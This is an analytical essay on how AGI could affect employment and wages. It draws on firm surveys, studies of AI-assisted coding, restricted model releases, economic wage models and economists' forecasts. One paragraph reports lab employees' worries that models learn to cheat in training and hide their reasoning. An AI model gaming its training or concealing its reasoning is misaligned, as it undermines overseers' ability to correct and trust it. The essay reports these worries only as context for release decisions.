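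The reasons firms gave for not using AI suggest which obstacles AGI would remove. About half said AI didn't suit their kind of work, about a quarter said it wasn't yet good enough to help, and more than a third worried about its accuracy or reliability. Better AI would remove most of these obstacles, at least for desk work. But about as many firms worried about privacy, security or confidentiality as about accuracy or reliability. These were around 13% of all service firms, and a more capable AI might worry them just as much. Roughly a third lacked staff with the skills to use AI, which would matter less if using it were like briefing a colleague. Cost was one of the least common reasons.

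Among service firms that used AI, 4% had laid people off because of it in the previous six months, up from 1% a year earlier, and no manufacturers had. More firms had changed their hiring. About 15% of service firms had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, and 13% had hired more to help them use AI. These are shares of firms, so they don't show whether the total number of jobs rose or fell.

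Retraining was the most common response, at just over a third of the service firms using AI and more than 20% of the manufacturers. Most of the retraining taught people to use AI in their existing jobs. One firm used AI to handle its accounts payable and receivable, with a person overseeing the work. An accountant's job might begin to change in much the same way.

Employers have been poor at predicting their own responses. In 2025, 13% of service firms using AI expected to lay people off in the following months and nearly half planned to retrain staff, according to Fortune (2025). In the next survey, 4% had laid people off and just over a third had retrained staff. HR Dive reports that about the same share had expected layoffs in 2024, and very few of those firms made any. The comparison is imperfect because each survey asks about the next six months and the last six, so it misses layoffs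 in the autumn and early winter. Even so, employers' stated plans probably reflect their worries better than they predict their actions.

Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School told the Harvard Gazette that only about a third of companies' AI experiments succeed, although he and Accenture estimate that AI could already automate or assist 41% of all work tasks. He suspects the causes are faulty data and a lack of formal training, which leaves employees using AI "like glorified Google". Their managers see poor results and decide that AI isn't worth much attention.

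Fuller thinks this is temporary and expects cheaper, more specialised agents to raise adoption. A success rate of one third may not slow a persistent firm much, because if its attempts were independent, it would have a 70% chance of at least one success in three attempts. Firms that give up after one failure would take years to put AGI to work.

### More code, few more products

Programmers have adopted AI earlier and more heavily than most workers. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that it has accepted, and set no limit on how much engineers could spend on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024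 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The announcement itself changed little. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and had doubled after about nine months of use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it, so the researchers prefer a more cautious estimate of 1.5x. They consider the company close to a best case.

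Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so their age may not be the reason for the larger gain. Still, the pattern resembles electrification, where factories gained little until their owners redesigned them.

The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so there were twice as many per reviewer. The company coped mainly by having AI review the code. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. The data showed no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, but that measure would miss many kinds of defect.

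*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the same strain at other organisations. Developers who used AI reviewers reported no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. One company, StrongDM, has instructed its AI agents that people must not review code.

Faster coding has so far led to only slightly more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

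| Stage of production | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to steps that people still do, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 means not easily. With equal weight on the two inputs, chosen here for simplicity, and both starting at 1, the formula for one stage is:

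output = (½ × AI output⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI's output doubles and human effort stays the same, total output rises by 21%. If AI's output becomes infinite, total output rises by only 26%.

That ceiling exists only because human effort stays fixed. AGI could review and release the software as well as write it, so the estimate describes today's AI better than AGI. The ceiling would still apply wherever a law, an insurer or a customer required a human step. An accounting firm whose AI could prepare unlimited tax returns could still complete only as many as its licensed staff could read and sign.

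Customers can be a bottleneck too. The number of new apps in major marketplaces has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four marketplaces Demirer and colleagues studied. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. A new accounting firm run by AI could have similar trouble attracting clients. But the marketplaces don't include software that companies build for their own use, so these figures may leave out some of the benefit.

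The ten-year forecaster's estimate of three years for deployment looks plausible for remote work at firms that want to change, since one willing company doubled one measure of its output in ten months using AI well short of AGI. Twenty years is plausible for plumbing and perhaps for hospitals, but ordinary desk work would probably take that long only if laws required human workers or clients insisted on them. AGI could also start to affect jobs long before deployment finished, because the 15% of service firms that cut back their hiring did so while few of their workers used AI.

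### AI that nobody outside the company can use

Employers can't start adopting AGI until its developer gives them access. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to a little over 40 organisations because of its hacking ability, and it expected other companies to release models with similar powers within six to 18 months (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). In August, it described another model, "Model 2", which it had no plans to release but which its staff were using heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one Mythos had brought (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

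The Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises a November Axios report that many employees at the two companies doubted whether their strongest models were safe to release. Their main worries were that models learn to cheat in training and increasingly hide their reasoning. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training them. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back releases even when this was costly.

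Governments can also interrupt deployment. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* quotes Anthropic's account of an American order barring foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To comply, Anthropic had to abruptly switch off both models for every customer. A firm that had replaced its accountants with one of them would have been left with nobody to do its accounts. Investors and executives complained about such ad hoc decisions in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Employers who fear another interruption may keep more staff than they need.

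If one company holds a model back, employers have to wait only until a competitor sells something similar, which Anthropic estimated would take six to 18 months for Mythos. If all the leading companies held back for safety reasons, the wait could last until someone solved the safety problem or one company released its model anyway. AGI might then exist for years while almost everyone's pay was unaffected.

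A company can also profit from a model without releasing it. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that one option under discussion is to offer limited access through business, scientific and mathematical applications. An AI company could go further and sell completed financial accounts without selling access to the AI that prepared them. Accountants could then lose clients to a model that their own firms could not buy.

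## Once AGI is in use, would wages fall at once, later or never?

The two imaginary forecasters in the first calculation allowed one year and six years for pay or jobs to respond once employers had put AGI to work. Economists' models give a much wider range. In some, wages collapse before AI can do every job. In others, wages rise for years before falling, and in a few they never fall. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about what would be scarce in an economy with a nearly unlimited supply of artificial workers.

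### Ten times the workers, the same tools

Economists often describe output as a function of two inputs:

Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

*Y* is output, *K* is capital, such as buildings and machines, and *L* is labour. The number α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. In a competitive market, employers pay a worker what one more worker would add to output, which works out as:

wage = (1 − α) × (K ÷ L)^α

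Pay therefore depends on how much capital each worker has to work with.

Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, argues that AGI would act like an enormous increase in *L*. Suppose, for illustration, that α is one third and AGI supplies nine artificial workers for every human one while capital stays the same. Labour grows tenfold, so the wage falls to (1/10)^(1/3), or 46%, of its old level. An accountant on $80,000 would then earn about $37,000, because another accountant, human or artificial, would add only that much to output.

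If AGI multiplied the labour supply by ten, a worker who had earned $80,000 would get back to that pay if capital also grew tenfold, or if technology made the whole economy 2.15 times as productive. Whether wages fell in the meantime would depend on how fast the labour supply grew. If the increase took 20 years, capital would have to grow by about 12% a year to keep wages level, or technology improve by about 4% a year. If it took five years, the figures would be about 58% and 17%.

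Barnett thinks other capital could easily grow more slowly than the world's computing power, which doubles every few years. Doubling the American railway network, for example, would take decades of planning and permits. But AGI could also help build infrastructure and do research, and he thinks wages could plausibly hold steady or rise for many years after firms had deployed AGI widely.

Barnett is more pessimistic about the long run, because the supply of land is fixed. If landowners received 5% of income, then multiplying both labour and capital by ten would lower wages by 11%, and multiplying both by a million would halve them. Better technology can offset this for a long time, but not for ever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses there is a one-in-three chance of wages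 falling below subsistence before 2045, and a two-in-three chance before 2125. Pay in rich countries could halve and still be above subsistence.

The same example shows why wages are a poor early signal. Suppose labour and capital both grow tenfold. The accountant still earns $80,000, but output is ten times larger and people do only a tenth of the work. Human workers' share of income has fallen from 67% to under 7%, and the owners of the artificial workers receive the difference.

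### The race between automation and capital

AI is more likely to take over work gradually than all at once. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh model production as requiring many small tasks of differing complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain complexity, and that limit rises as computing power grows. The tasks complement each other, so doing more of one is of little use without doing more of the rest.

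Each task that machines take over has two opposite effects on pay. It raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also crowds people into fewer tasks, where an extra person adds less. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as:

K ÷ L > share of tasks machines can do ÷ share only people can do

In this model, one unit of capital can do as much of an automated task as one worker. The model starts with 4.6 units of capital per worker and machines that can do 61% of tasks. If capital never grew, labour would stop being scarce when machines could do 82% of tasks.

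The table shows pay as a percentage of its starting level, calculated from the model's wage formula and these starting values. The calculation assumes that technology doesn't improve in any other way.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Capital unchanged | Twice the capital | Five times the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 146 | 190 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 | 259 |
| 80% | 44 | 119 | 310 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 | 174 |
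| 100% | 36 | 36 | 36 |

If nobody invests, wages fall from the start, as in the first column. If the economy invests quickly, it could move diagonally through the table, with wages rising from 100 to 156 and then 310 before falling to 174 and then 36. In the last row, machines can do everything, so a worker earns the same as one unit of capital, and wages are the same however much capital there is.

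Whether wages eventually collapse depends first on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. The brain is a finite computer, which suggests that there is. If so, automation finishes within a finite time and wages collapse, however much people save. If there are always more complex tasks for people to do, the result depends on how quickly AI takes them over. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, wages grow 2% a year for ever if AI takes over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Wage growth is fastest when AI takes over 9% a year and slows at higher rates. Above 18% a year, which would halve the remaining human tasks about every four years, capital can't accumulate fast enough and wages collapse.

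The exact thresholds depend on generous assumptions, under which a fully automated economy grows 18% a year, so the pattern is more reliable than the numbers. The pattern implies that very fast wage growth wouldn't be reassuring, because wages in this model grow fastest when automation proceeds at half the pace that would make them collapse.

Korinek and Suh simulated several paths. They took the 20-year and five-year deadlines from Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that AGI could arrive within five to 20 years.

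| Path | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise indefinitely, roughly in line with output growth of 2% a year |
| Machines can do every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Machines can do every task within five years | They collapse after about three years |
| Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |
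| As in the first path, but production also needs a fixed resource, such as minerals | They peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25 |
| AI also automates research | They rise faster and faster |

These years count from the start of the transition. On the 20-year path, wages collapse before AGI in the strict sense arrives in year 20, so the "years for pay to respond" in the detection sum would be negative. In the model, firms also automate each task as soon as it is profitable, so the deployment delays in the previous section would make every date later.

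For AGI that can do an accountant's work but not a plumber's, the long-tail path is the closest match, where wages fall and then recover within about a decade. Someone who compared pay only in the first and fifteenth years might conclude that nothing had happened.

Wages recover only if investors keep adding capital. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, describes models in which they don't, because automation reduces saving and the capital stock shrinks, or because most people can no longer afford what firms produce. A chip shortage could also change the order of events. In an extension of Korinek and Suh's model, AI suddenly becomes able to do many tasks, but there is no computing power to run it on. Wages then fall as firms install chips, and start to rise again once machines do all of those tasks.

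The simulations in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) show the more familiar order, in which more productive capital raises wages at first but displacement eventually cancels the whole gain.

### A ceiling set by computing power

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) looks at the end of the process, when AI can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Producing energy and advancing science are likely examples. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can grow without more of it. Hospitality and the arts may be examples.

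As computing power grows, the economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work. After that, nobody can earn more than it would cost to replace them:

highest possible wage = value of a unit of computing power × units needed to do the worker's job

If an AI accountant cost $40,000 a year to run, no firm would pay a human more than that for the same work. A similar limit applies to wages for supplementary work. People may go on doing it, but only because they are cheaper than the computing power that could replace them.

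Pay doesn't fall to zero in this model, because computing power always has some other valuable use. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), by contrast, the price of work that is easy to measure heads towards zero as computing gets cheaper. Pay for work that is hard to measure rises with productivity until somebody finds a way to measure it. The accountant's bookkeeping would lose its value before her judgement about whether to believe a client did, but a new way of scoring that judgement could make it cheap too.

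Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked the old way, they would produce as much as they used to. If they had been adding less than that to the AGI economy, the move would raise total output, which is impossible if the economy is already efficient. So their wages in the AGI economy must be at least as high as they were before AGI.

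That proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo accepts that it fails if workers in the zone would have to compete with AGI for other finite inputs, although he thinks AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. Barnett argues that they would have to compete, since they would still need land to grow food. Much of Restrepo and Barnett's disagreement is therefore about how scarce such resources would become. The proof also covers only the total, so many people could earn less even if it holds.

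The world's computers could take years to match the combined computing power of human brains. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain, and a 2023 estimate of 10^21 for all the world's computers. If computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would match eight billion brains between about 2035 and 2040. By Restrepo's formula, people could then receive at most half of all income. If AI needed only a thousandth of a brain's computing power to do the same work, the date would be about seven years earlier. On this very rough calculation, labour could keep a large share of income for years after AGI exists.

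Restrepo describes two ways that wages could come to match the cost of the computing power needed to replace workers. If computing power is the constraint, automation is gradual. Total wages rise throughout, though pay for a particular skill falls for a while each time AI takes over part of the job. If computing power is plentiful and algorithms are the constraint, the changes are abrupt. An accountant's pay might jump when AI takes over her bookkeeping, because clients still need her for everything else. Once AI could do the rest of her job too, her pay would suddenly drop to the cost of the computing power needed to replace her.

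### How the labour share can fall while wages rise

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, derives conditions under which more AI raises wages but lowers the labour share. They depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour. More AI lowers the labour share if σ is above 1, and it raises wages if σ is below 1/α. With α at 0.33, both happen when σ is between 1 and about 3.

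The formula for the wage shows why:

% change in wage = [(1 − α) − (1 − 1/σ)] × s × % change in AI capital

Here *s* is AI's share of the income that labour and AI earn together. Yango puts this share at 20.6%. The first term, (1 − α), is the gain from higher output. The second, (1 − 1/σ), is the loss from AI displacing people, and it grows as AI becomes a better substitute for them. The table shows the effect of 10% more AI capital, with other capital and working hours unchanged.

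| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.4% | +3.4% | +2.1% |
| 1 | +1.4% | +1.4% | No change |
| 2 (Yango's baseline) | +1.4% | +0.4% | −1.0% |
| 3 | +1.4% | About 0 | −1.4% |
| Perfect substitutes | +1.4% | −0.7% | −2.1% |

The last row is Barnett's case, in which an artificial worker can do anything a human can. Yango considers a σ above 3 implausible given existing estimates. But those estimates come from technology that could do only part of people's work, and AGI, strictly defined, could do all of it. As AI improved, the economy might therefore move down the table, with wages rising at first and falling later. The labour share would fall for most of that time.

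Autor and Kausik (2026) report in *Resolving the automation paradox* that America's labour share fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019. The average hourly wage is the labour share multiplied by output per hour, so wages still rise after a fall of that size if output per hour grows by more than 16%.

Autor and Kausik go further and estimate that the falling labour share caused 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They also estimate that a lower share would raise wages in all 12 rich countries they studied. These estimates deserve little weight, because they depend on the logarithm of capital per hour worked, and therefore on the unit of measurement. With the same fitted parameters, counting American capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would reverse the conclusion. The theory also assumes competitive markets. As Autor and Kausik point out, wages would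 fall too if the labour share fell because firms had more market power.

### Crowding into physical work

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, model AI that can do desk work but not physical work. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people can do remotely, and a physical sector, whose work requires someone on site. Each sector needs the other. For example, better lesson plans help a school only if there are teachers in the classrooms.

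As AI takes over intelligence tasks, displaced workers move to physical jobs. Körding and Marinescu describe two opposing effects on wages in their Transformer article, *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*. Cheap intelligence makes physical work more valuable, for example when AI improves a restaurant's marketing and food purchasing. But more people compete to do that work with a limited amount of equipment. In their baseline simulation, the first effect is larger early on and the second is larger later, so wages rise and then fall.

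How far wages fall, if they fall at all, depends on how easily virtual services can replace physical ones. Wages end up higher than before automation if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, but much lower if it is 0.9. Investing in physical capital also helps wages, because a displaced accountant who becomes a plumber needs a van and tools.

The baseline holds the amount of AI capital fixed while AI takes over more tasks. Kording and Marinescu also simulated five years of automation in which AI capital kept growing. When it doubled every six months, wages rose and then levelled off. When it doubled every 24 months, they rose more slowly. At the slower rate, wages fell only when virtual and physical services could easily replace each other. Since the world's AI computing power now doubles in about nine months, the simulations with growing AI capital look more realistic than the baseline.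 They are still a poor guide to AGI that can control capable robots, because it would also compete for physical jobs such as plumbing.

In the model, people can change sectors instantly and everyone earns the same wage. In reality, an accountant would need years to qualify as a plumber, so accountants' pay would probably fall well before plumbers' pay did, and plumbers' pay might rise in the meantime.

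In Kording and Marinescu's model, automation can't reduce wages unless the share of workers in intelligence jobs falls first, so a falling share is a warning sign. (The Transformer article mistakenly warns of a rising share.) A falling share doesn't prove that wages will fall, because output may grow enough to make up for workers crowding into other jobs. The economy may also have been on the rising part of the curve for some time. Kording and Marinescu estimate that computers had automated about 14% of intelligence tasks by 2018, if technology caused all of the decline in routine desk jobs.

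### New jobs, human service and comparative advantage

Korinek doubts that new kinds of work would protect wages, because machines could learn the new jobs too. Korinek and Suh explain that new jobs recombine old tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, involves deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the answer and judging whether it is good enough. This argument is strong for AI that can do everything, but weaker for AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, which could leave some desk tasks to people. New jobs could grow around those tasks and delay a fall in wages for years.

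People may also prefer a human for some jobs, such as priest, judge or lawmaker, which Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic jobs". In their model, enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. They doubt that all these jobs would survive, since human judges would be hard to defend if AI judges were demonstrably fairer. Restrepo argues that enough computing power could make up for a missing human touch. An AI therapist, for example, might know its patient perfectly, never tire and be available at any hour.

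That argument works for patients who want to get better, but not for those who want to talk to a person. Restrepo's model assumes that a large but finite amount of computing power could make up for the absence of a person, which is the point in question. The preference for a person might still not support many accountants. Many people would probably like a human accountant, but far fewer would pay ten times as much for one.

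Governments could also protect human work by slowing automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, the pace of automation that maximised wage growth departed from the 20-year path in year 14, and wages kept growing instead of collapsing. The slower pace reduced output only a little at first, but eventually the economy lost almost everything it could have produced.

Another common objection to the claim that wages would fall is comparative advantage. Even if AI is better at everything, it can't do everything at once, so there will be work for people in whatever they are least bad at. Barnett accepts this but points out that it doesn't guarantee good pay. If an hour of AI accounting costs $1, a human accountant can always find work, but only at $1 an hour.

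Restrepo adds that in the textbook version of the argument, two countries specialise and trade with each other. But when one of them is vastly larger, it produces both goods and sets the prices, and the small country has to accept them, as humans would in an economy with AGI.

### Which figures would move first

Rising wages after AGI arrives would be consistent with most of these models. Even in the milder scenarios Anthropic published for 2030, wages are flat or rising, depending on the industry.

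| Model | Would ten years of rising wages after AGI arrives contradict it? |
|---|---|
| Barnett, with capital fixed | Yes, if firms were using huge numbers of artificial workers |
| Barnett, with growing capital and better technology | No, he thinks wages could rise for many years |
| Korinek and Suh, with a limit to human tasks | Only if machines were doing all the work and other technology had stopped improving |
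| Korinek and Suh, with no limit | No, as long as automation is slow enough |
| Restrepo | No, since total wages can rise throughout |
| Kording and Marinescu | No, since wages rise first in the baseline |

Barnett's odds imply a two-in-three chance that wages will still be above subsistence in 2045. A forecaster who shared those odds and saw this happen would lower their estimate of the chance of a fall below subsistence by 2125 only from two thirds to one half.

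The share of people in desk jobs should be among the first figures to change, since firms can hire fewer desk workers. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, could fall at about the same time. Pay in the most exposed occupations would probably change next. Average pay should change last, because it includes both occupations that lose, such as accounting, and those that gain, such as plumbing. It can also rise even if most people earn less. In one version of Korinek and Suh's model, a shrinking group of highly skilled workers earns more and more while everyone else's wages collapse.

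A forecast of the effects of AGI therefore needs one date for jobs and another for wages. The fifty-year forecaster's six years may be too long for hiring and far too short for average pay. The labour share would also be better evidence than wages. If AI had done most desk work for ten years and the labour share had not fallen, Barnett and Restrepo would both need to explain why. Korinek and Suh's version in which people never run out of tasks would be the easiest of these models to reconcile with that result.

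## How large an effect do economists expect, and by when?

Wage models show which way pay could move, but not how far by a given year. Forecasts that give sizes and dates range from an extra half a percentage point of unemployment to a tripling of the unemployment rate within ten years.

### A survey of economists

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked five groups for forecasts of the American economy for specific dates, published in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

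The economists who responded may not represent their profession well. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts of all kinds, and only 147 finished the survey. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from a group of famous economists that included Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers to correct for experience and continent, which made the forecasts of labour force participation more extreme.

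Each participant gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

- *Slow*: AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- *Moderate*: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
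- *Rapid*: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can outdo every freelance programmer, paralegal and clerical worker, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counts toward a scenario only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The rapid scenario is therefore close to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and in it AI could do the accountant's work and probably much of the plumber's. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely employers use it.

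On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6% and the public gave it 18.1%. Economists then forecast the economy twice, once based on all their beliefs about AI and once assuming rapid progress. The table shows their median forecasts.

| Measure | Recent value | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid |
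|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation rate | 62.6% | 61.0% | About 59% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Median household income, adjusted for prices | $80,610 | $83,967 | $87,000 | $93,175 | $100,000 |
| Share of wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

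Economists expected unemployment of 5% in both years, or 6% if AI progress was rapid. AI company staff and policy researchers expected 8% in 2050 if progress was rapid.

Even in the rapid scenario, these changes have precedents. According to a summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, annual labor force participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had jobs, and the richest tenth last held 80% of American wealth in 1939. No median forecast came near the 30% annual growth that some writers on transformative AI have discussed.

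Economists attribute only part of the expected fall in participation to AI. Even if AI progress is slow, they expect the rate to drop to 59.2% by 2050, mostly because the population is ageing. In the rapid scenario they expect 55.0%, which is 4.2 percentage points lower, or about 11 million of America's 270 million adults. Karger and colleagues round this to 10 million lost jobs. The comparison is rough, because the slow scenario also includes some AI and a world with rapid progress would differ in other ways.

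These economists also expect participation to be 59% in 2050 even if AI does little, while the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects about 62%. By the economists' forecast, then, a fall to 59% would not be a sign that AI had had a large effect.

The economists' medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist's 80% range for 2050 ran from 1.0% to 7.0% for growth and from 45.5% to 61% for labor force participation. When Karger and colleagues pooled all the economists' forecasts for that scenario, they found about a 14% chance that participation would be below 45%. Multiplying that by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives roughly a 2% chance of participation that low, which at today's population would mean at least 45 million fewer people working or looking for work.

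Economists most often explained their modest growth forecasts by pointing to slow deployment, and many cited electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. Others mentioned ageing, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may also have stayed too close to past trends because the survey displayed historical data prominently.

In the rapid scenario, economists expected white-collar work to employ 20–21% of the labour force in 2050, about the same as now. They expected blue-collar work to fall from 13% to 8%, perhaps because the scenario includes capable robots, and care and service jobs to rise from 46% to 57%. Superforecasters expected white-collar work to shrink to 16%, and AI experts expected it to shrink to 18%.

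### Whether economists disagree about AI or about its effects

Two economists can give different forecasts because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Karger and colleagues tried to measure which matters more by splitting the variance of the forecasts into four parts.

| Source of variance among economists' forecasts | GDP growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
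|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in economists' forecasts comes from uncertainty rather than disagreement. Economists disagree far more about outcomes in a given scenario than about which scenario will happen.

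A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. If, for example, one economist at 6.7% and another at 20% agree that rapid progress would lower participation by four points, their overall forecasts differ by only half a point. If two others both give rapid progress a 14% chance, but one expects participation of 60% without it and the other expects 56%, their overall forecasts differ by about three and a half points.

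But the second pair might disagree about immigration or retirement rather than AI, and the calculation would still count this as disagreement within a scenario. So Karger and colleagues go too far when they conclude that economists differ mainly over the effects of capable AI. The scenarios also describe AI only up to 2030, so if two economists agree about 2030 but expect very different AI in 2045, the figures for 2050 would make them appear to disagree about economics.

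Karger and colleagues contrast their result with that of Tom Cunningham, an economist who reviewed published forecasts in 2025 and concluded that people disagreed about how capable AI would become rather than how AI of a given capability would affect the economy. Both could be right about the people they studied, because the published forecasts include some by AI company staff who expect far more capable AI than most economists do, whereas few economists in the survey put the probability of rapid progress much above 20%.

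If economists came to expect rapid progress, their forecasts would probably change only a little. If we treat their medians as averages, raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% would lower forecast participation in 2050 from 58.3% to about 57% and raise forecast growth from 2.5% to about 2.9%. There is some evidence that they would react this way. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than before, but its economic forecasts stayed much the same.

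### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues, economists at Anthropic, built a model that estimates wages and unemployment in 2030 from assumptions about AI, instead of asking people what they expect. They attach no probabilities to their three scenarios, which they call modest, substantial and extreme change.

In the model, AI can take over tasks only in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and accounting, which employ 62% of workers. It doesn't directly affect the work of everyone else, including plumbers, because the model leaves out advances in robotics.

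Productivity rises with the amount of work AI does and the saving each time:

productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × share of tasks AI can do × share of those that firms do with AI × saving per task

In the substantial scenario, AI can do 30% of the economy's tasks by 2030, firms use it for 40% of that work, and the saving is 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to a 57% rise in productivity on those tasks. With a labour share of 0.6, the result is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%.

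Workers and the owners of capital then divide that gain:

0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in the price of using capital ≈ productivity gain

In the model, investors can't keep up with demand for computers and buildings, so capital costs 4.6% more to use and wages rise by only about 2%. If investors could add capital without limit, the price of using it would stay the same and wages would end up about 5.5% higher than without AI.

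In the model, unemployment comes from two kinds of delay. When AI takes over some of the accountants' tasks, firms want fewer accountants at the current salary. Firms would keep them all if pay fell far enough at once, but pay closes only half of the remaining gap each year, so firms lay people off. The second delay is in finding new work, because jobs are then growing mainly in other occupations, where a laid-off accountant has trouble competing with experienced applicants. Her search there is normally 17% as effective as in her own occupation. Korinek and colleagues assume 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one, partly because so many people would be looking at once.

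The table gives the assumptions and results for the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions* | | | |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity on those tasks | +35% | +57% | More than doubled |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each one automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *Results* | | | |
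| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share, from 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Jobs in cognitive occupations since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

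In the extreme scenario, the plumber would earn a third more than without AI, while the accountant would earn slightly less than she did in 2026, if she still had a job. Total labour income would be almost the same as without AI, so nearly all the extra output would go to the owners of capital.

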